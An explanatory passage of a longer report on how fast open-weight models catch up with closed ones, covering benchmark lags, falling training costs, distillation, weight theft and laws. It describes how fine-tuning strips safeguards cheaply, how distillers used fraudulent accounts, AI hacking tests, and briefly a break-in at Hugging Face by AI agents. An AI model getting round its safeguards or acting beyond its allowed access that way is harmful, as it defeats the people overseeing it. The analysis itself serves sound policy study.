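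This method measures how old a closed model's achievement was when an open model matched it, but people who worry about proliferation usually want to know how long today's best closed models will stay unmatched. The average lag excludes achievements that no open model has matched yet, so it could stay at a few months while one dangerous ability remained unmatched for years.

Results also vary from one benchmark to another, so Epoch AI combines many of them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

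score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had no benchmark in common.

A single number doesn't show how a model's abilities differ between skills. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the equation predicted, and worse on one that involved images. An open model could therefore match a closed one on the index and still be well behind it at hacking or biology.

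The lag also depends on who is trying to catch up. In late 2025 the ten strongest models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on this scale. The frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the richest developers were just over four months apart, even though most of them kept their weights and many of their methods secret.

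### Current figures for open-weight models

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day up to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model at the time and measured its lag from the latest date when no closed model was clearly better. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

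Under a stricter test, which required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The margins of error are several points wide, so nobody can be sure which of these two models Kimi K2.6 had matched.

The best open model was also about 8 points behind the best closed one on an average day, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Edwards and Emberson compare this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Judged by OpenAI's own progress, open models might therefore seem more than four months behind.

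Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why their figure may be too low. Leading companies do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of about four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on eight private ones. A likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more to the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data.

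Some of the difference may have other causes. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty set-ups at those companies can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the material in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised closed models' scores. The analysis relied on an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge which measurements to accept, though the researchers checked its decisions and sometimes overruled them.

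It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated it at an average of three months, so on that index it has grown slightly. WeirdML's developers found that it was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. But AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* said the lag had shrunk over two years, to between four and eight months. AISI's own tests of hacking ability, published in July 2026, also found that it was shrinking.

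The lag in months can also be short even when the gap in ability is large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both scored about 51, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Index of many benchmarks, since January 2023 | 3 months |
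| AISI, December 2025 | Other organisations' data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Same index, since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
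| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |

### When a matching score is not a matching capability

In the hacking tests, the time taken to match an earlier model depended on the task. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, on 70 short tasks that each required a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at every level of difficulty. In simulated computer networks, where models had to carry out a whole attack by themselves, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

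Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, so even the stronger models might have done worse against a well-protected company.

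AISI warns against applying its results beyond hacking. It also says the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Adding four to seven months to April gives a date between August and November 2026, but this assumes that an unusually large advance is as easy to copy as the smaller ones before it.

The later test of Kimi K3 supports the warning. According to The Decoder, K3 was the best open-weight model so far at hacking, ahead of GLM-5.2, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. K3 never managed the hardest part of the test, running code of its choosing, so the lag there still could not be measured in months.

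### From GPT-3 to o1

Earlier replications took longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, after spending at least $4.6 million on computing to train it. In May 2022 Meta gave researchers OPT-175B, a deliberate imitation of about the same size. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to have matched GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took more than a year to match it on the WeirdML benchmark.

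If R1 matched o1-preview, the lag fell from about two years to four months in three generations. But R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) goes further and claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests that R1's scores were a poor guide to its usefulness. The paper considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that produce Anthropic's revenue. Judged by economically valuable work, an open model took much longer than four months to match the closed models of 2024.

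DeepSeek also had an easier task than Meta. It already had a large base model, DeepSeek-V3, and mainly had to add a new kind of post-training, while Meta had to do an enormous training run to match GPT-4. A capability that comes from a new technique may spread faster than one that comes from scale, though these cases are too few to establish a rule.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The replications of GPT-3 became cheaper as well as more numerous, which matters when deciding what a safety policy should try to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between a frontier target, which covers whatever systems are the most capable at the time, and a fixed-capability target, which covers one set level of ability, however cheap it becomes. Preventing misuse is usually a fixed-capability target, since a person who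 wants help engineering smallpox only needs a model good enough to provide it.

Toner says it is often only a couple of years before something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb requires less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and governments would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

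If the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, the cost after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t,

where C₀ is the cost when somebody first achieved it. Suppose that C₀ is $100 million, which is about the most that GPT-4 reportedly cost, and that a small organisation could afford $100,000. The cost must fall a thousandfold, and this takes log(1,000) / log(g) years.

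Two studies from December 2025 give very different values of g. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data. It also cites an older estimate of 3 for 2012 to 2023, which covers only the first stage of training.

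| Annual fall in cost (g) | Source of the rate | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate that MIRI cites | 6.3 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.9 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.5 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 |

Ho and colleagues first worked out how much a model improves when its developer uses the same methods with more computation. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods, then calculated how much extra computation would have had the same effect. On their scale, better methods added about 0.297 units a year, while multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168. Better methods therefore reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year.

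The 0.168 figure is the weak point because it comes from only twelve models in three families that Meta released. The Llama 2 family alone gives a saving by a factor of about 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. The whole range is 1, which means no saving, to 50. The thousandfold fall would take 1.8 years at 50 and would never happen at 1.

MIRI used a more direct method. For each of a series of capability levels, it plotted the models that had reached the level with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. A few unusual models can greatly change such a line. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* mentions that Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation, was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less about a week later. The line for that level implied an absurd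 saving of about 30,000-fold a year, although nobody had improved the methods tenfold in that week.

Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. But newer models may look more efficient than they are, because their developers trained them for these tests or because they do more computation when answering. The author estimated 20 for the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. A critic who had called the method unreliable made a forecast that implied a fall of about 13-fold, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the likely result.

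Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a 10-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At the best-guess rate, the cost would fall from $100 million to $100,000 in three years, though it could plausibly take anywhere from under two years to ten.

Comparing two individual models gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, and that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as many, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. This implies that the computation needed to reach GPT-4's level fell at least 2.8-fold a year, and probably more, since DeepSeek-V3 was also better.

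The formula leaves out improvements in hardware. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, and including this would shorten the longest time in the table from 6.3 years to 4.8. The price of the final training run also excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, and these costs may not fall at the same rate.

A constant g may also be wrong, because some methods save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM, an older design, in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. If many improvements work this way, the cost of a fixed capability will fall more slowly as the necessary training run gets smaller, and the last part of the fall to $100,000 could take longer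 than the formula predicts.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs help the leaders too. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which each developer gets better performance for the same money. They illustrate both with three kinds of actor: large investors at the frontier, secondary actors such as smaller AI companies, and individuals or academic groups with little computing power. Large investors reach a new capability first, followed by secondary actors and eventually individuals, but by then the large investors have moved well beyond it.

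The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021, an example of the access effect. Such falls don't put all developers level, because of the performance effect. If better methods benefit all developers equally, the leaders can stay ahead indefinitely.

In practice they may benefit more than the others. Their spending has risen from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 three years later. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders had to rediscover the improvements or learn them from former employees.

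The leaders' advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a company that spent a billion dollars on the problem would gain almost nothing. Some dangerous uses, such as help with a biological weapon, may also reach a point where better performance adds little.

### How far the followers depend on the leaders

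The strongest evidence against rapid proliferation is that very few organisations are doing the copying. The leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's data for early 2026 came mainly from a handful of Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. WeirdML's results back to July 2024 hardly changed when its developers left out every open model from outside China. These companies also have large computing resources. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, more than a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

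Companies that are catching up may also rely on the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's index score less than six months after GPT-5's release, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest it used about an eleventh of the computation. Even if the computation needed for a given score fell sixtyfold a year, an elevenfold reduction would take about seven months. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot may have used its computing power better or trained for the tests, but it may also have learned from the leaders' models.

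Distillation can save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, an early example from before chatbots, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and required about 3% of the computation. A developer can also use a stronger model to write training examples or help its engineers. MIRI includes all of this in its estimate, reasoning that existing models will normally help people build later ones. This is reasonable for predicting how fast copies will appear while the leaders sell access to their models. It is less useful for predicting how fast the followers would advance if the leaders stopped, or kept their best models to themselves.

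The followers may need the leaders for discoveries as well. Research described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the largest past improvements in methods took a lot of computation to develop and test. A small group might be able to use such an improvement after reading about it, but would have had little chance of finding it. Followers can still copy the leaders today, because the leaders sell access and some of their methods get out.

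A model that is cheaper to train can be more expensive to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers. The best results increasingly come from models that reason at length, which raises the cost of each task. However, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen. The MIRI analysis cites an estimate that the cost of reaching the same benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year.

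### What the rates mean for states, companies and small groups

Many governments could already pay $100 million for a training run, so falling costs do little to change whether a state can afford a GPT-4-level model. A lack of chips or experienced staff is more likely to prevent it from training one, and in that case it can download an open-weight model. Matching the frontier is harder because a government has to keep up with the leaders' rising spending, and the falling cost of older capabilities does not help with that.

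For companies, the rate at which the cost falls matters a great deal. A company that can spend a tenth as much as the leader did must wait for the cost to fall tenfold. That takes about two years if the cost falls threefold a year, fifteen months if it falls sixfold, ten months if it falls 16-fold and seven months if it falls 60-fold. Open-weight models come mostly from companies like this, and their measured lags fit the faster rates better than the slower ones. But distillation may account for part of that speed, and high scores on public tests may make the followers look closer to the leader than they are.

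At the rates in the table, a small group with $100,000 to train a model from scratch would have to wait about two to six years, or longer if it lacked the necessary skill. Hardly any such group has a reason to wait, because it can download a model that a company has paid to train. Its lag is then roughly the open-weight lag of four to ten months, plus the time it needs to remove the model's refusals. This depends on a few companies continuing to publish their weights. If they all stopped publishing models above some level of ability, small groups would again have to steal such a model or wait for training costs to fall.

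A group that downloads a model still has to run it, and the largest models need far more computing power than a laptop has. But the group can rent computers, and a long hacking attempt already costs little. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attack on its simulated networks. At the developers' advertised prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

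## What safeguards can do on each route to an unsafeguarded system

A small group that downloads a model also gets any refusals its developer trained into it, but these are among the easiest safeguards to defeat. A company that keeps its weights private can do more to stop people from distilling or stealing its model, but it can't stop a rival from training a comparable one independently. The rival's model will have safeguards only if the rival chooses to add them or the law requires them.

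### Released models

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and this can undo safeguards the developer trained into it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, had consistently defeated earlier attempts to build lasting safeguards, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. This is probably because post-training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place.

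According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can do is make that training onerous. Thousands of altered text models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Developers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

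O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from all the text. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A milder one used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

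O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is fairly harmless but related to weapons. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models scored about the same as chance on it. The filtered models' scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

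The filtered models also resisted tampering better than any earlier ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the main rival method. This matters because a company that adapts a model for an innocent purpose could destroy its safeguards by accident.

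Ten times as much training can still be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can manage 100 training steps could almost certainly manage thousands more. Their four test runs took about 17 hours in total on two chips, or about 8.5 chip-hours each. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one such run at about $50.

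That price excludes the training text, which O'Brien and colleagues think could become the main obstacle. The research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good the text would have to be.

A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and no combination of defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks. Filtering seems to work on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, which did not help and often raised their scores. These findings all come from small models that had not been trained as chatbots.

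Later studies have made filtering more effective, but reversing it still takes few resources. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than these.

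Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but about as good at predicting others. The loss grew with the size of the model. But further training on the missing sequences restored the ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, with three billion weights. That cost also rose with size, so it might become a serious obstacle in much larger models. However, most of the missing sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for.

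Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the medical documents they had removed. In a model with about one billion weights, restoring the lost ability then took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the increase was only threefold. But the larger model had originally learned from about 20 billion tokens, so an attacker would need only about 0.01% as much text as the developer used.

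None of these experiments concerned hacking, for which filtering may be least suitable. A model that helps programmers fix software flaws must be able to recognise them, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely related abilities. They also mention an ineffective attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss. For a model such as GLM-5.3, whose main danger is its ability to find and exploit flaws, there is no good evidence that any safeguard would still work after the weights are released.

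### Distillation

Developers of closed models say they have caught rivals distilling their models. In 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). A year later Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

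A single request from a distiller can look ordinary. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same narrow task. It traced them to the companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

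Anthropic responded with better detection tools, stricter identity checks for the types of account that distillers used most, and warnings to other developers and cloud companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These measures make distillation harder but do not prevent it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that there "isn't an immediate silver bullet", according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts to siphon*. When Anthropic bans an account, the networks that resell access open another. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought records of other people's conversations with the models. Those people used legitimate accounts, so the company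 may have nothing suspicious to detect.

The accusations have since become broader. In a February 2026 letter, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American developers and that Chinese methods had become more elaborate, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The Chinese government rejected the claims.

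Chinese developers probably did distil American models on a large scale, since two companies and three agencies describe it similarly. But outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind the accusations, and how much the copying helped is much less certain. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI industry.

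The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples from R1 and other sources to train a set of smaller reasoning models, so its 150,000 exchanges could have mattered. Anthropic also has an interest in how large the benefit is, because it supports restrictions on selling chips to China and argues that people who take Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed are overlooking distillation. Companies outside China also learn from their rivals' models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among others, to produce early training data.

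Anthropic also says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, but it published no test of this. The claim must be true of filters and identity checks, since they are not part of Claude's answers, but a model trained on another's refusals can learn to refuse. The campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, which would have produced few refusals to learn from.

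A distiller can also copy restrictions selectively or train its own, so a distilled model has the safeguards that its new developer wants. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious requests, but nobody outside the company can tell whether Z.ai copied those refusals or trained them itself.

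The original developer's safeguards limit what a distiller can collect. If a filter prevents Claude from writing a working attack, no rival can use that attack as a training example. The rival may still get much of the ability indirectly, because a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at hacking too.

### Theft of the weights

Somebody who steals the weights doesn't have to collect examples. The usual scale for judging how well a company protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

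| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels are demanding because a company has to defend against many distinct types of attack, any one of which could be enough to steal its weights. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number at 38 in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

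Outsiders know little about which level the leading companies have reached. *Security*, a talk published by Far.ai, says companies do not state their level publicly and that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. That is roughly the aim of SL3, but Anthropic's statement does not show that its security meets that aim. Anthropic has since stopped promising to reach the higher levels on its own.

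No company is publicly known to have reached SL5. Security specialists have only recently begun to write down its requirements, in a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national "sprint" to reach SL5. The proposal seems to assume that companies are unlikely to get there soon without help.

Even SL3 would be worth having, because it would keep the weights from almost everyone except a few states. Those states are also the most able to train a strong model themselves, and they would have reasons to keep a stolen one secret. But a criminal or a disgruntled employee might put the weights online, where anyone could download them. A leak can also start outside the developer. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared on the internet, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

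Protecting the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a company cannot isolate its best methods the way it can isolate a set of files, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can reveal some of these methods in a short conversation.

### Independent building and the reach of the law

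Governments can require companies to add safeguards they would otherwise leave out, but must first decide which developers to cover. Most laws do this with a numerical threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties apply to foreign companies that offer the model in the EU and to open-weight models, but the Act does not cover AI made exclusively for military use.

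Some very capable models already fall below the EU threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about a third of the threshold compute, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a little over half. These models are not necessarily exempt, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it. But someone has to identify each model and make the case for designating it, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

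A fixed threshold becomes less protective every year as methods improve. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, exactly what a dangerous ability requires when the law takes effect, and the computation needed falls sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. A developer could then produce the ability with 1.7 × 10^24 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two, far below the threshold. If the computation falls only threefold a year, the figure after two years is 1.1 × 10^24, about a ninth of the threshold.

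Regulators could lower the threshold as fast as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold a year, the threshold would fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 operations after three years, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The law would then cover a great many universities and small companies, most of them with harmless models. If the threshold stays where it is, the leaders will keep using more computation and more and more ordinary commercial models will cross it. Regulators may then want to raise it, which makes sense for a frontier target in Toner's sense but would be a mistake for a fixed-capability target such as help with a biological weapon.

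Other laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, select developers by revenue. California's SB 53, from 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue threshold spares small companies, and better training methods do not directly change which companies it covers. But it misses start-ups that live on investors' money, government laboratories with no sales, and people who fine-tune released models at home. As training becomes cheaper, more of the people who can produce a given ability will fall below the threshold.

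A state also has limited power over a foreign company that only publishes files on the internet. It can fine a company that has offices or customers in its territory, but it cannot make people abroad delete a model. In September 2026, President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers even fewer developers. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

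All these rules mainly cover large companies already known to regulators. That is a serious gap if the worry is that somebody, somewhere, will build a dangerous system, but the gap is smaller for the next few years, while few others can afford to train a frontier model. The important exception is the companies behind the leading open-weight models, which are mostly outside American jurisdiction.

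### What an imperfect safeguard is worth

Safeguards are more useful than some people infer from these gaps. DeepSeek's release of cheap open models had no effect on the safeguards of more capable closed models, and the best open models still trail those by months. Pan and Cheng (2025) therefore went too far when they wrote, in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, that DeepSeek's models had put an end to detecting misuse and to "the possibility of enforcing safety guardrails". They still wanted safeguards, and proposed taxing AI products according to how much each could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, to give developers a reason to add protections or restrict access.

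A safeguard can be worth having even if some people get past it, because the group it stops and the group that gets past it differ in size and in how dangerous they are. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 1,000 people a year want to use a closed model for a serious attack. Most have little technical skill, and the safeguards stop nearly all of them. The few experts usually get past the safeguards and are also much more likely to succeed in an attack.

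| Group | People per year | Share that safeguards stop | Chance of success with the model's help | Expected attacks without safeguards | Expected attacks with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little skill | 900 | 95% | 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Competent | 90 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.036 |
| Expert | 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Total | 1,000 | 91% | | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The safeguards stop 91% of would-be misusers but only about 53% of the expected attacks, because they work worst against the people most likely to succeed. So a company that reports how many misusers it has blocked may make its safeguards seem more effective than they are. Still, the safeguards raise the average time between successful attacks from about three and a half years to more than seven and a half.

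If an equally capable model without safeguards becomes freely available after eight months, attackers can use it instead, and the expected number of attacks returns to 0.28 a year. Over two years, the safeguards then reduce the expected number of attacks by only about 18%, from 0.56 to 0.46. Most of the safeguards' value therefore depends on how long the closed model stays ahead, and on whether anyone uses that time to improve defences.

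The example assumes that attackers need skill to get past a safeguard, which is truer of closed models than of open ones. One competent person can remove the refusals from an open model and publish the result, and everybody else only has to download it. If somebody publishes a way past a closed model's safeguards, the company can fix the flaw.

Safeguards also hinder honest users, so doing some good isn't enough to justify them. Anderljung and Hazell argue that limits on a model's capabilities are most justified when the possible harm is very severe, when other measures would not be enough, and when the limits can target misuse narrowly. That standard strongly supports blocking help with biological weapons, but it gives little support to refusing to explain something in any chemistry textbook, which would inconvenience students and hardly delay a criminal.

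Safeguards can also prevent accidents, whether or not anyone copies the model. Better confinement could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, even if every other company had ignored safety. Safeguards against losing control can do the most good at the few identifiable companies that run the most capable systems before anyone else has them. They would not restrain a careless developer who reached the same level a year later, but that developer could learn from what had worked.

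## Whether governments can stop the spread by controlling chips and releases

Governments that can't make every developer add safeguards could instead try nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI from careless or hostile people by denying them what they need to get it. A government might control the advanced chips needed to train a large model, or the publication of a model's weights, which let others use the model without training one themselves. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but no American rule stops a company from publishing weights.

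### The case for denial

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the case by comparing advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They don't propose to keep powerful AI from China. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Nonproliferation is for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, whom such threats might not deter. It has three pillars:

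- Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from diverting them.
- Information security means keeping model weights and unpublished research away from rogue actors.
- AI security means putting safeguards on the systems that the public can use.

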